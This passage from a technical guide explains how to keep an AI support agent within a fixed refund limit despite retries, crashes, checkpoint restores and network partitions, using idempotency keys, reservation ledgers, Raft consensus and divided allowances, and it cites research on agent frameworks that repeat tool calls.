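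The harness then keeps one record per claim, with a random key inside it:

```text
refund(claim):
    record = look up the record for this claim
    if record is "spent":
        return the saved result
    if record is "reserved" or "unknown":
        if the first attempt was less than 24 hours ago:
            send again with the saved key       # no new unit
        else:
            pass the claim to staff
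    if there is no record, or it is "cancelled":
        reserve a unit and save a new key, in one transaction
        send with that key
```

The harness saves the key before the first attempt because a run restored from a checkpoint might otherwise generate a different one. It uses a new key to retry a cancelled refund because version 1 of Stripe's API would return the old error for the old key. This is safe only because a refund marked as cancelled in the ledger hasn't been paid and can't be paid later. If the model submits a different amount while the outcome of the first request is unknown, the harness must settle that outcome before sending the new amount.

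Li recommends much the same rule, with the harness replacing whatever key the model supplies on a retry.

### Two keys and one last unit

A key identifies an action but doesn't limit how many actions the agent takes. Suppose the agent is limited to 10 refunds per session and has made 9 when two calls arrive together for different claims. Each call has its own new key, so the payment service correctly pays both, and the session reaches 11. Only the limiter's conditional update can block one of the calls.

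The update and the key each stop one of these errors:

| Protection | One refund sent twice | Two refunds compete for the tenth unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Customer paid twice | 11 refunds |
| Key only | Customer paid once | 11 refunds |
| Conditional update only | Customer paid twice, ledger shows one | 10 refunds |
| Both | Customer paid once | 10 refunds |

A key also works only at the receiver that stored it. Some shops switch to a second payment company when the first stops responding. The second company has no record of the key, so if the first one did pay, the customer gets the money twice. The same happens if the agent issues a gift card after a refund that timed out but went through. The harness should allow another route only after confirming that the first payment failed and can't still go through.

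### When the ledger update is retried

The limiter usually reaches its ledger over a network, so a reply from the database can get lost just as one from the payment service can. Suppose the session has made 8 refunds. The limiter adds one to the reserved total, the database saves the change, and the connection drops before the reply reaches the limiter. The limiter retries, and the database adds another one. The ledger now shows 10, although only one refund is in progress. When that refund succeeds, the ledger moves one unit from reserved to spent and shows 9 spent and 1 reserved. No refund belongs to the remaining reservation, so nothing will ever settle it, and the next customer gets a false stop. If this happened with every refund, the limiter would stop the agent after five.

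Repeating the update causes a different error when only one unit is left. With 9 refunds made, the first update raises the total to the limit of 10. When the limiter repeats the update, the condition fails because no units are left, and the limiter refuses the refund even though the ledger already holds a unit for it.

Both errors keep the agent below its limit, so a test that checks only for overshoot won't find them. As with payments, the fix is to give the update an identifier that the database can recognise, and the record for the claim already provides one.

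```sql
BEGIN;

INSERT INTO refunds (claim, idempotency_key, state)
VALUES (:claim, :key, 'reserved')
ON CONFLICT (claim) DO NOTHING;
-- If no row was added, roll back and continue from the existing record.

UPDATE ledger
SET    reserved = reserved + 1
WHERE  session_id = :session
AND    spent + reserved + unknown + 1 <= 10;
-- If no row changed, roll back and refuse.

COMMIT;
```

The database allows only one record per claim. If the first try committed, the retry adds no record, and the limiter reuses the existing reservation with its key. If the first try never committed, the retry inserts the record and increases the total. The limiter must try the insertion before it checks the total, or a retry of the tenth refund would be refused. If the claim was cancelled, the limiter changes the existing record back to reserved and gives it a new key instead of inserting another record.

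If two calls for the same claim arrive at the same moment, the second waits until the first has committed, then finds the record, so the ledger counts only one unit. Both calls may then send the refund, but they send the same key, so the payment service pays once.

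## Keep the count through crashes, timeouts and restored checkpoints

With one record and one key per claim, repeating a refund is harmless as long as the key remains valid. But if the harness crashes partway through a refund, a new process has to finish it using only what the old one saved. Whether the count stays correct depends on the order in which the harness saves its data.

### One refund in five steps

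1. Reserve. One database transaction creates the refund's record, with its key, and adds one to the reserved total.
2. Record the intent to send. The harness saves the time of the first attempt in the record.
3. Send the request with the key.
4. Receive the outcome.
5. Settle. One transaction saves the reply and either moves the unit from reserved to spent or, if the refund failed for good, frees it.

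A crash can come between any two of these steps:

| Crash comes | Ledger holds | Has the customer been paid? | What the new process does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 commits | Nothing | No | Starts the refund from the beginning |
| Between 1 and 2 | A reservation with no send time | No | Frees the unit, or continues with the same reservation |
| Between 2 and 3 | A reservation with a send time | No | Marks the refund unknown and sends again with the saved key |
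| Between 3 and 4 | A reservation with a send time | Perhaps | The same |
| Between 4 and 5 | A reservation with a send time | Yes, if the reply reported success | The same |
| After 5 | A spent unit and the saved reply | Yes | Gives the saved reply to the model |

The new process can't distinguish between the three cases that have a send time, but the saved key makes the repeat safe in all of them. Once the key may have expired, the unit stays in the count and a staff member takes over.

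Zhang's runtime is more cautious because many outside services don't accept keys. After a restart, it never repeats an action that may have started. It can query the service to find out what happened, but only if a developer has supplied a way to do so. It runs this check before clearing old reservations, since a reservation that looks abandoned may belong to an action that succeeded.

Without step 2, the reservation would still protect the count, but the new process couldn't distinguish a refund that was never sent from one that was, and would have to treat both as unknown. Zhu and Wang keep the two states separate for the same reason. They warn that a routine job for releasing pending reservations could otherwise free units whose payments had gone through. However, a crash just after step 2 ties up a unit even though no request was sent.

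The old process may also be slow and not dead. Suppose recovery finds a reservation with no send time and frees the unit, and then the old process wakes up and sends the refund. To prevent this, both processes must make a conditional change to the same record:

```sql
-- The harness, just before it sends:
UPDATE refunds SET first_sent = now()
WHERE  claim = :claim AND idempotency_key = :key
AND    state = 'reserved' AND first_sent IS NULL;

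-- Recovery, to free the unit of a refund that never left:
UPDATE refunds SET state = 'cancelled'
WHERE  claim = :claim AND idempotency_key = :key
AND    state = 'reserved' AND first_sent IS NULL;
```

Only one of the two updates, the harness's or recovery's, can change the row. If the harness's update changes nothing, the harness must not send. Recovery lowers the reserved total in the same transaction as its update. The update condition includes the key because someone may reserve the same claim again later. The new reservation has a new key and an empty send time, so the old process can't use it by mistake.

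### Why the ledger can't wait for the payment

The simple design in the opening example pays each refund before counting it, so if the harness crashes between the two steps, that refund is never counted. If the agent makes one refund at a time and the harness crashes in that gap *c* times, the agent can make 10 + *c* refunds before its ledger reaches 10. With parallel calls, a single crash can leave up to four refunds uncounted.

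Ideally, the payment and the ledger entry would succeed or fail together, but the payment company's systems are outside the shop's database transaction. Suppose the harness opens a transaction, adds one to the ledger, sends the refund, and loses its database connection before committing. The database undoes the addition, but the customer keeps the money. To share the transaction, the payment company would have to hold each refund open until the shop's database commits or rolls back, and then do the same. Public payment services rarely offer this. The shop therefore has to accept that the two records will sometimes disagree, and make sure that when they do, the ledger has the higher count.

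### A timeout that frees a unit

When a request gets no reply, its unit stays reserved and the agent can't use it. A developer may be tempted to free the unit after a few minutes. Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which a coordinator may make two payments and gives one unit each to two workers, A and B:

| Event | Units available | Units reserved or spent | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workers receive their units | 2 | 0 | 0 |
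| B makes a payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A reserves its unit and sends a payment request, but gets no reply | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The controller times out, declares A dead and frees its unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B receives the freed unit and makes another payment | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A's request completes late | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The workers have made three payments on a budget of two. Idempotency keys wouldn't have helped, because these are different payments, each with its own key. If the session had made 8 refunds and two subagents held the last two units of the refund limit, the same events would bring the total to 11. As with retries, a longer timeout doesn't solve the problem.

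### Six states for each unit

Zhu and Wang prevent this by treating the budget as a fixed set of units, each of which is always in exactly one of six states:

| State | Meaning | In the shop's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Available | A worker may spend it | The part of the 10 not yet in use |
| In transit | One worker has given it up and another has not yet accepted it | Not needed while all workers share one count |
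| Reserved | Set aside for an action that has not left | Reserved, with no send time |
| Quarantined | The action may have left and its outcome is uncertain | Reserved with a send time, or unknown |
| Committed | The action happened | Spent |
| Forfeited | Nobody could establish the outcome, and an administrator gave the unit up | Unknown for good |

The totals must always satisfy this equation:

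> available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

The refund agent's rule, spent + reserved + unknown ≤ 10, only limits the units in use. The equation also accounts for the rest of the budget, so if an auditor adds up the six totals for a budget of 10 and gets 9, a unit is missing.

A ledger can balance even when actions exceed the limit. In every row of the counterexample, including the last, available units plus reserved or spent units came to 2. Zhu and Wang therefore add a second condition, that every real effect must match exactly one record whose unit is quarantined, committed or forfeited, and that no record may cover two effects. A's late payment breaks this condition because B has already spent the unit that should have covered it.

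The way to satisfy both conditions is to restrict how a unit leaves quarantine. A timeout can prompt the system to ask what happened, but it can never make the unit available, and neither can a dead worker or a lost connection. The same events then go differently (no unit is in transit, so the table leaves that state out):

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
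| B has made one payment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A reserves its unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A's request may have left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The controller times out; B asks for another unit and is refused | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ending 1: the service confirms A's payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ending 2: the service proves the payment did not happen and cannot happen later | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
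| Ending 3: an administrator gives up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A lookup that finds no payment isn't enough for ending 2, because the request may still be on its way. The service must also guarantee that it will reject the request if it arrives later. The shop usually still wants the customer to have the refund, so it can often avoid this problem by sending the request again with the same key. Doing so doesn't prove that the first attempt failed, but it leads to one payment and a definite answer. The shop needs that proof only if it no longer wants to give the refund.

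Some actions use less than the amount reserved. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an action reserves 1,000 cents and three calls. The receipt shows that it used 730 cents and one call, so 270 cents and two calls become available again. That receipt is final, so if a second receipt for the same action lists 820 cents, the system rejects it and investigates.

### What the guarantee needs and what it costs

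Zhu and Wang prove that effects never exceed the budget if nine assumptions hold:

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a budget or a share of one | A worker spends units that nobody issued |
| Each database saves related changes together or not at all | A crash leaves a unit in two states, or in none |
| The system issues each budget once and decides each unit's fate once | A repeated message frees the same unit twice |
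| The system correctly identifies each action and its cost before sending | An action uses too few units |
| The receiver carries out each key at most once, and can block requests from workers that someone has replaced | A retry pays twice, or an old request arrives after its unit has been reused |
| The receiver enforces the maximum charge | One action costs more than its reservation |
| The receiver's reports are true and complete | A false report of failure frees a spent unit |
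| Software between the components preserves every identifier | The ledger and the receiver match different records |
| The agent has no other way to act | Payments never reach the ledger |

The shop can meet most of these assumptions itself, but those about the receiver depend on the payment service. If the agent's own report is the only evidence of what happened, the ledger will still add up, but it may not match the real payments. Zhu and Wang work for Accentrust, which develops agent-governance technology, though their proof can be checked without relying on its products.

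The main drawback is that units can stay locked permanently. A unit stays in quarantine until someone learns the outcome, and some services offer no way to find out. A unit in transit can get stuck if its destination never responds. Forfeiting a unit cleans up the record but doesn't return the unit, even if later evidence shows that the payment never happened. A refund agent with two permanently unknown outcomes can make only 8 confirmed refunds, and the limit may wrongly block a ninth. A faulty worker can also lock up its whole share by starting actions that never finish, so Zhu and Wang recommend capping how much one worker can reserve.

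If staff want the agent to continue, they can issue a new budget of one or two units. This raises the maximum the agent could have paid, so the shop should record it as a new permission and leave the old units as they are.

### A checkpoint must not bring back the old count

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't refund what the agent has spent, so the ledger has to be stored where a restore can't overwrite it. Zhang's runtime restores the agent's memory but keeps the record of outside actions. A new agent copied from a checkpoint must also reserve its budget from what its parent has left now, not from what the parent had when the runtime saved the checkpoint.

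*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it gets stuck. The system restores the agent's context and workspace files, and in tests with two models, agents using it completed more tasks than those using the alternatives. But it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the support agent kept its refund count in a workspace file, a rewind would reset the count to its value at the checkpoint without reversing any refunds issued since. The agent keeps a summary of the failed attempt, but the model writes that summary, so it can't replace a ledger.

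Restored agents also tend to repeat earlier actions. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools for reported problems with the side effects of tool calls. They list at least 45 reports, from eight or more for LangGraph to one each for OpenHands and Vercel's toolkit. In CrewAI, for example, agents ran twice and resent emails, and in the automation tool n8n, retries repeated charges. Zheng and colleagues conclude that none of the 12 ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The counts don't show which framework is safest, because popular frameworks attract more reports and some reports concern other faults.

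The researchers then ran Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank. The bank recognised repeated transfers by a reference number, which the agent generated. In ten trials, a transfer went through and the agent was then restored to a checkpoint saved just before it. All ten produced a duplicate transfer, while ten runs without a restore produced none. This is a small test of one model, with the checkpoint in the worst possible place, so it doesn't show how often duplicates occur in normal use. But any restored model writes its request again, and rounding differences in the hardware can change details such as the reference number, even at the setting meant to make output repeatable.

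Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called replay-or-fork, which keeps a log outside the agent of every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the system returns the saved response instead of running the tool again (replay). If the purpose differs, for example because the recipient has changed, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task (fork). Zheng and colleagues did not build this system, and they note that the language model could misjudge a call.

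The refund agent's claim records already handle replays without a second model. Forks, in which the shop restores a session and deliberately tries a different approach, need an additional rule. Refunds on both branches must count against the same limit of 10 because both cost real money.

Restoring the ledger's database from a backup can also erase its record of recent refunds. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar bug report for Vault, a product that stores passwords and access tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore. Before the limiter starts again, the shop should compare the ledger with the payment service's list of refunds and add whatever is missing. It should also hold units for requests that were in progress, since these may not be on the list yet.

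### What frameworks repeat after a crash

Some frameworks promise not to repeat finished work. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, a separate paper from the one on budget overruns, tested what five of them do. The main tests used scripted steps in place of a language model, and a log outside the framework recorded every effect:

| Framework | Result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated a finished step after a crash, but not after a normal pause for approval |
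| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated a finished step after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | One way of waiting for a person repeated earlier work, as its documentation warns; another did not |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeated nothing |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeated nothing when it loaded a saved state |

In LangGraph, the step ran again even though its result was already in the database. LangGraph's documentation says it saves these results so that successful steps don't have to run again. Khan also killed a two-step LangGraph program after each of its five writes to storage. Finished work ran again in all four cases where the program had not yet completed.

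CrewAI's documentation says its checkpoint feature resumes without repeating completed work. In the test, a step that should have run once ran twice, but the framework's own total was correct because it had rebuilt the total from the starting values. If that step had been a refund, the customer would have received two, but an auditor who checked only the framework's state would have seen one.

A restart can also leave two processes resuming the same task, for example when a monitoring system wrongly reports that the first has stopped. Khan had several processes resume one paused LangGraph task at the same time, after a single approval. The approved action happened once per process, in all ten runs with two processes and all ten with 16. A second process can join in until the approved step finishes, so a slow payment request prolongs the risk. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval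 in the shared database before it continues, and only one can succeed. The refund ledger also protects against this, because every process finds the same claim record and sends the same key.

These tests show how particular versions can fail, but they don't measure how often. Two other LangGraph faults appeared in version 1.1 and were gone by 1.2.9, so a developer should repeat the tests after each upgrade.

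### What durable execution engines leave to the tool

Durable execution engines, such as Temporal and Restate, are designed to let a program continue after a crash. The engine saves the result of each step. After a crash, it reruns the program's code from the beginning, but uses the saved results of finished steps instead of running them again. Khan counts this kind of replay as a correct way to resume, but didn't test either engine.

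The guarantee covers only steps whose results the engine has saved. If a refund goes through and the process crashes before the engine records it, the engine runs the refund step again. A developer can forbid the retry, but then nobody knows whether the customer was paid. As with the harness, the tool needs to accept a key that makes repeating the refund harmless. The engine also doesn't enforce the limit, so the program still has to reserve a unit before the refund step.

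Zheng and colleagues point out that these engines assume a program will send the same request when it retries. Developers should therefore save each model response as a separate step, so that after a crash the engine reuses the original tool call instead of having the model write a new one. This doesn't help if someone rewinds the task to a point before the model responded, because the model will then write a new call. A key based on the claim number works after both a crash and a rewind.

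### Compensation does not undo an overshoot

Developers often pair these engines with compensation, in which a second action makes up for an earlier one that can't be rolled back. If the agent makes an eleventh refund, the shop could charge the customer's card again for the same amount. This is useful for recovery, but the agent has still exceeded its limit, and the new charge may fail, cost a fee or upset the customer. Zhu and Wang and Zhang both require separate permission for a compensating action.

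In the shop, recovering the money should reduce the recorded loss but leave the refund count at 11. If each recovery lowered the count by one, an agent could repeatedly pay a customer, take the money back and pay another without reaching its limit.

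## Choose where the count is stored and whether it needs consensus

Recovery works only if the ledger still holds every reservation that the limiter has acted on. If a store confirms a reservation and later loses it, the limiter will give the same unit to another customer. The shop could keep its ledger in four places:

| Store | If the harness crashes | If the store's machine fails for good | How it can miscount |
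|---|---|---|---|
| The harness's memory | The count is lost | The count is lost | A restart begins at zero, and two processes each keep their own count |
| One durable database | The count survives | Refunds stop until someone restores a backup | The backup lacks recent reservations |
| A database with delayed copies | The count survives | A copy takes over without the latest reservations | The replacement gives out the lost units again |
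| Three machines using consensus | The count survives | The other two continue with the full count | A repeated update counts twice unless it carries an identifier |

Memory is the fastest store, and it suits a limit that can end with the process, such as a cap on retries within one run, where losing the count leads to some extra requests. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends such a cap, plus a shared counter in a fast database for all the runs in progress, because limits on single runs don't protect the whole system. Memory can't hold the support agent's refund count, because the session can span several processes and losing the count costs money.

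A durable database writes each change to disk before confirming it, so the count survives a crash of the harness or a restart of the database. While the database is down, the limiter can't reserve anything, so the agent may miss refunds it should have made but won't exceed the limit. Some databases have a faster setting that confirms a change before it reaches the disk. The ledger shouldn't use it, because a power failure could erase a reservation after the refund has gone out.

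### A copy that is slightly behind

Many companies keep a copy of their database on a second machine, ready to take over if the first one fails. The primary, which is the machine that accepts updates, sends each change to the copy. To save time, it often confirms the update to the caller before the copy has received it. With 8 refunds made, this can happen:

| Event | Total on the primary | Total on the copy | Refunds sent |
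|---|---|---|---|
| Eight refunds paid | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The primary reserves units 9 and 10 and confirms both, and the harness sends the refunds | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| The primary fails before it copies the two reservations | – | 8 | 10 |
| The copy takes over and allows two more refunds | – | 10 | 12 |

Each conditional update worked correctly on the machine that ran it. A takeover that loses *r* reservations allows up to *r* extra refunds. If the copy was a minute behind and the agent had made all 10 refunds in that minute, the session could reach 20 refunds.

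The takeover also loses the claim records and their keys. Suppose the ninth refund went through but its reply never arrived. When the model retries that refund, the harness finds no record of the claim, creates a new key and pays the customer a second time.

The primary could instead wait for the copy before confirming each update. But if the copy stops responding, the primary must either refuse all updates or continue alone, in which case its own failure can lose reservations again. And when messages from the primary stop, the copy cannot detect whether the primary has failed or the connection has broken. If it takes over while the primary is still running, both will accept reservations. A third machine helps with both problems, because any two of the three can continue together and no machine can act alone.

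### What the store must guarantee

The delayed copy isn't linearizable. Herlihy and Wing, in *Axioms for Concurrent Objects* (1987), define linearizability as each operation appearing to take effect at a single instant between the caller's request and the reply. Their example of a violation is a queue in which one process finishes adding *x* before another begins adding *y*, yet *y* comes out first. With a linearizable count, once the limiter has received confirmation of unit 10, every later reservation must start from a total of at least 10, whichever machine handles it, unless something has released a unit.

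Zhu and Wang allow several machines to hold a ledger as long as its transactions are linearizable and durable.

Database companies more often promise serializability, which means that transactions give the same results as if they had run one at a time in some order, though not necessarily the order in which they really happened. Suppose a manager lowers the support agent's limit from 10 to 8 and the database confirms the change. A serializable database could still admit a ninth refund a minute later by treating it as if it had come before the change. A linearizable database couldn't, because it must place the refund after a change that was already confirmed.

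Herlihy and Wing prove that a system is linearizable if each object in it is. The shop could therefore keep the session's ledger and the company's ledger in separate stores, and each would still be correct. But reserving a unit in both ledgers or neither would require a transaction that covers both. Linearizability also doesn't determine whether an update took effect when its reply is missing, because the definition permits either outcome.

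### One reservation in a group of three machines

Consensus can provide linearizability on machines that sometimes fail. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes a consensus procedure called Raft. Each machine keeps a log, a numbered list of commands, and works out the current count by carrying out the commands in order. Raft keeps the logs in agreement. As *From Consensus to Chaos* (2026) explains, machines that start in the same state and perform the same operations in the same order end in the same state.

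Suppose the session has made 9 refunds. Machine 1 is the leader, which handles all requests, and machines 2 and 3 are its followers. The tenth reservation goes like this:

1. The limiter sends the leader a command to reserve one unit for a claim if the total is below 10.
2. The leader adds the command to its log as a new entry. The entry includes its position in the log and the number of the current term, a period in which there is at most one leader.
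3. The leader sends the entry to machines 2 and 3.
4. Machine 2 stores the entry and replies. Two of the three machines now hold it, which is a majority, so the entry is committed and no later leader can remove it.
5. The leader carries out the command, which raises the total to 10, and confirms the reservation to the limiter.
6. Machine 3 was slow and stores the entry later. Each follower carries out the command once it learns that the entry is committed.

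If two calls compete for the last unit, the log puts their commands in order, and every machine admits the first and refuses the second.

Suppose machine 1 fails just after step 5, before machine 3 has the entry. With a delayed copy, a failure at this point led to 12 refunds. In Raft, the leader sends its followers regular messages called heartbeats. When these stop, each follower waits a random time, and the first to finish starts a new term and asks for votes. It needs two of the three votes, including its own.

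If machine 3 requests a vote first, machine 2 rejects the request, because a Raft machine never votes for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The more up-to-date log is the one whose last entry has the later term, or the longer one if the terms are equal. When machine 2 requests a vote, machine 3 grants it. Machine 2 becomes the leader with a total of 10, so it rejects the eleventh refund. The same rule works in larger groups because any two majorities share at least one machine. A group of five can keep running after losing two machines.

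Machine 1 might also be running but cut off from the others. It may still act as leader for a while, but it can't copy a new entry to a majority of machines, so it can't confirm any reservations. When the connection returns, it receives a later term number from the others and becomes a follower. If a leader fails before any other machine has stored an entry, the reservation may disappear. This does no harm, because the limiter never received a confirmation and so never allowed the refund.

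Developers should use an existing consensus implementation, because simple-looking shortcuts can fail. For example, an entry from an earlier term can be overwritten even after it has reached a majority of machines, so a new Raft leader treats older entries as committed only after it has committed an entry from its own term. Ongaro and Ousterhout quote the developers of Chubby, which is based on Paxos, an older procedure. Those developers found significant gaps between the published algorithm and the needs of a real system, and expected their final system to rest on "an unproven protocol".

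### What consensus leaves to the harness

The three machines agree on the contents of the ledger, but the payment service isn't part of the group. If its reply gets lost, the harness still can't determine whether the customer was paid. If the payment request were inside the Raft command, the group could send the refund three times, because every machine carries out every command. The harness has to wait until the reservation is committed and then send the payment request itself, with the claim's key.

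A retried ledger update can still count twice, as it can with a single database. The shop's claim records prevent this for reservations. The programming tutorial *implementing raft part 5 exactly once delivery* uses a more general method. Each client has an identifier, and each of its commands has a higher number than the last, so a Raft database can skip commands it has already carried out.

Retrying a write of a fixed value is safe without this protection only if no other update comes in between. Suppose the ledger holds 8. Call A writes 9, but its reply gets lost. Call B reads 9 and writes 10. A's retry then writes 9 again, so the count is one too low and allows an eleventh refund.

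The database etcd uses Raft and is linearizable, but jetcd, a Java library for it, retried failed requests automatically. According to the tutorial, Jepsen, which tests distributed databases, found that these retries broke linearizability for programs using the library, and recommended turning them off. An auditor should therefore check both the database and the library that connects the limiter to it.

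### Two workers and one last unit

A machine that loses contact with the majority has to stop confirming reservations. Zhu and Wang prove that when a unit belongs to no particular worker, no protocol can let every worker keep confirming reservations for it during a partition (a network failure that separates groups of machines).

Suppose the session has made 9 refunds, and workers P and Q both know that one unit remains. The network then separates them. The designer wants two guarantees:

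- Local availability: either worker must approve a request for the last unit, using only the information it has.
- Conservation: at most one refund may use that unit.

Now compare three possible histories:

| History | Request reaches P | Request reaches Q | Who approves | Refunds from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | P, because local availability requires it | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Q, for the same reason | 1 |
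| 3 | Yes | Yes | Both | 2 |

In history 3, P has the same information as in history 1, so it makes the same decision. Q has the same information as in history 2, so it approves too. Two refunds then use one unit, which breaks conservation.

The proof already assumes that neither worker crashes and that both have reliable storage, so better hardware doesn't help. Random choices don't help either, because if P could approve in history 1 and Q could approve in history 2, the same random choices could occur together in history 3.

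A designer can avoid the contradiction by letting workers refuse requests, or by assigning the unit to one of them before the network fails. Raft uses the first approach. If the network cuts off one machine in a three-machine cluster, the other two can continue while the isolated machine confirms nothing.

### The CAP theorem and guaranteed progress

Zhu and Wang's result is closely related to the CAP theorem. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* traces the theorem to Eric Brewer, who in 2000 proposed a fundamental trade-off between consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Gilbert and Lynch proved a precise version two years later. As *proving PACELC* states it, if a network may lose any number of messages, the machines communicating over it can't provide a stored value that is always consistent and also eventually answers every request. "Consistent" here essentially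 means linearizable.

Designers can't choose a network that never fails, so their practical choice is what to do during a partition, although the name CAP can suggest that they pick any two of the three properties. A system that must behave like a single copy may have to delay operations until the connection returns. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) says computer scientists already knew about this trade-off in the 1970s.

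*Just-Right Consistency* (Shapiro, Bieniusa and colleagues, 2018) gives an example based on Denmark's prescription system. A patient has a prescription for one box of aspirin. He and an accomplice present it at the same time in two towns, where the pharmacies use separate copies of the database. Each copy shows one box remaining, so both pharmacies hand one over.

Shapiro and colleagues argue that designers don't have to make the same choice for every operation. A bank can accept deposits without coordinating its branches, because a deposit can't overdraw an account. Withdrawals need coordination only when the balance is low. Releasing a unit in the refund ledger is like a deposit, so only new reservations need an up-to-date total. If news of a release arrives late, the limiter may refuse a refund that would have fit within the limit, but it won't allow too many.

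*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) proves that if there is no limit on how long messages and machines may take, every consensus protocol can run forever without reaching a decision, even if every message eventually arrives and only one machine is faulty. *Paper summary* (2015), a blog post on Gilbert and Lynch's article, notes that the CAP theorem concerns a slightly easier problem, storing a value that machines read and overwrite. A known algorithm solves that problem under the same assumptions. That algorithm isn't enough for a refund ledger, because the machines must also agree on which of two calls gets the last unit.

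Raft therefore depends on timing to make progress, but not to stay correct. Each machine waits a random time before asking for votes, so several machines are unlikely to ask at once and split the vote. In Ongaro and Ousterhout's tests with five machines, choosing a new leader consistently took more than 10 seconds when every machine waited the same time. Adding up to 5 milliseconds of randomness cut the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. Bad timing can delay the support agent's refunds, but it can't let the agent issue an eleventh refund.

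### The delay beside a model call

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| One exchange of messages within a Raft group, including storage | 0.5 to 20 milliseconds, by Ongaro and Ousterhout's estimate |
| Detecting a failed leader and replacing it | 287 milliseconds, the median in the test above |
| Committing an update in Spanner/F1, a strongly consistent database system | About 100 milliseconds, according to Shapiro and colleagues |

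The figures are from 2018 or earlier, and storage has become faster since, but distance still adds delay. Shapiro and colleagues say that coordinating distant data centres takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

Each refund updates the ledger three times: to reserve the unit, to record the time of sending and to settle the outcome. Consensus therefore adds 60 milliseconds per refund if it adds 20 to each update, and 300 if it adds 100. If the model takes three seconds to write a refund call, these delays are 2% and 10% of that time, and a customer is unlikely to notice them. Three seconds is an assumption, but in Khan's tests just counting the tokens before a call took roughly one to two seconds.

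The delay matters more when many agents share one total. If each update takes 100 milliseconds and must finish before the next one starts, the ledger can handle only 10 updates per second. A shop that makes 5,000 refunds a day averages one every 17 seconds, so the ledger can easily keep up with even a company-wide refund limit. A token budget that thousands of agents update at every model call could exceed 10 updates per second. Raft can raise the maximum by processing updates in groups, but the developer would need to measure the gain.

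### When one database is enough

The support agent normally runs in one harness process in one region, so a conditional update in one durable database is enough. The database already puts parallel reservations in order, so consensus wouldn't make the count more accurate in normal operation. Consensus would mainly help if the database's machine failed during a session. The shop can handle that by stopping refunds and passing customers to staff, which costs less than running a group of machines. One database is still enough with resumed runs and subagents, as long as they all use it.

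If the shop still wants a delayed copy for the rest of its business, it can use one safely as long as a takeover doesn't immediately reopen the refund ledger. The limiter should refuse refunds in every session that was open when the primary failed, including sessions missing from the copy. Staff can then repair the ledger from the payment service's records, as they would after restoring a backup. New sessions can start at once, as long as the limiter still recognises claims from before the failure and leaves them to staff.

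One database stops being enough when the shop's needs change in one of these ways:

| New requirement | Suitable store |
|---|---|
| Refunds must continue within seconds of losing a database machine | A database that uses consensus, preferably one that a cloud provider runs |
| Workers in different regions share a limit, but can stop if they lose contact | A consensus group with machines in at least three regions |
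| Workers in different regions must continue when they lose contact | Separate ledgers, with units assigned to each region in advance |
| So many agents share one total that their updates form a queue | Units assigned to workers in batches, so that most reservations stay local |

A consensus group with one machine in each of three regions still has a majority if any one region fails. Putting two of the three machines in the same region would reduce delay somewhat, but losing that region would stop every refund.

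## Divide the limit among workers with bounded counters and leases

A shop may want refunds to continue in every region when the network between regions fails. Zhu and Wang proved that workers can't all keep approving refunds during such a partition if they share a unit of the limit that isn't assigned to any one of them, so the shop has to divide the limit beforehand. Each worker gets an allowance, a part of the limit that only it can use. Suppose the support agent's session now runs on three workers, A, B and C, in different regions, with a combined limit of 10 refunds.

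### Why an ordinary replicated counter can't enforce a limit

Databases that keep copies (replicas) in several regions often use conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs). *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro, 2018) defines them by two properties: a program can update any replica without contacting the others, and replicas that have received the same updates always reach the same state. The databases Riak and Redis offer CRDTs.

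In a simple CRDT counter, every replica stores one number per worker, for the refunds that worker has made. A worker raises only its own number, and the total is the sum. To merge two copies, a replica keeps the larger value of each number. Because the numbers only rise, the larger value is always the newer one. With one refund left, this can happen:

| Moment | A's copy | B's copy | C's copy | Total in each copy |
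|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine refunds made, all copies up to date | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 9 |
| Each worker makes one more refund | 5, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 2 | 4, 3, 3 | 10 |
| The copies merge | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 12 |

The merge causes no conflict and gives the correct count of 12, which a rule that keeps only the latest write would not. But this total is available only after the customers have received their money.

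Preguiça and colleagues explain that a replica can always accept an operation, whatever is happening elsewhere, but that some decisions don't fit this model. In an auction, for example, replicas can collect bids separately, but they must all agree before closing the auction and naming one winner. A CRDT counter is therefore suitable for a dashboard of refunds, but enforcing a limit requires a mechanism that can make a worker refuse a refund.

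### Rights to spend

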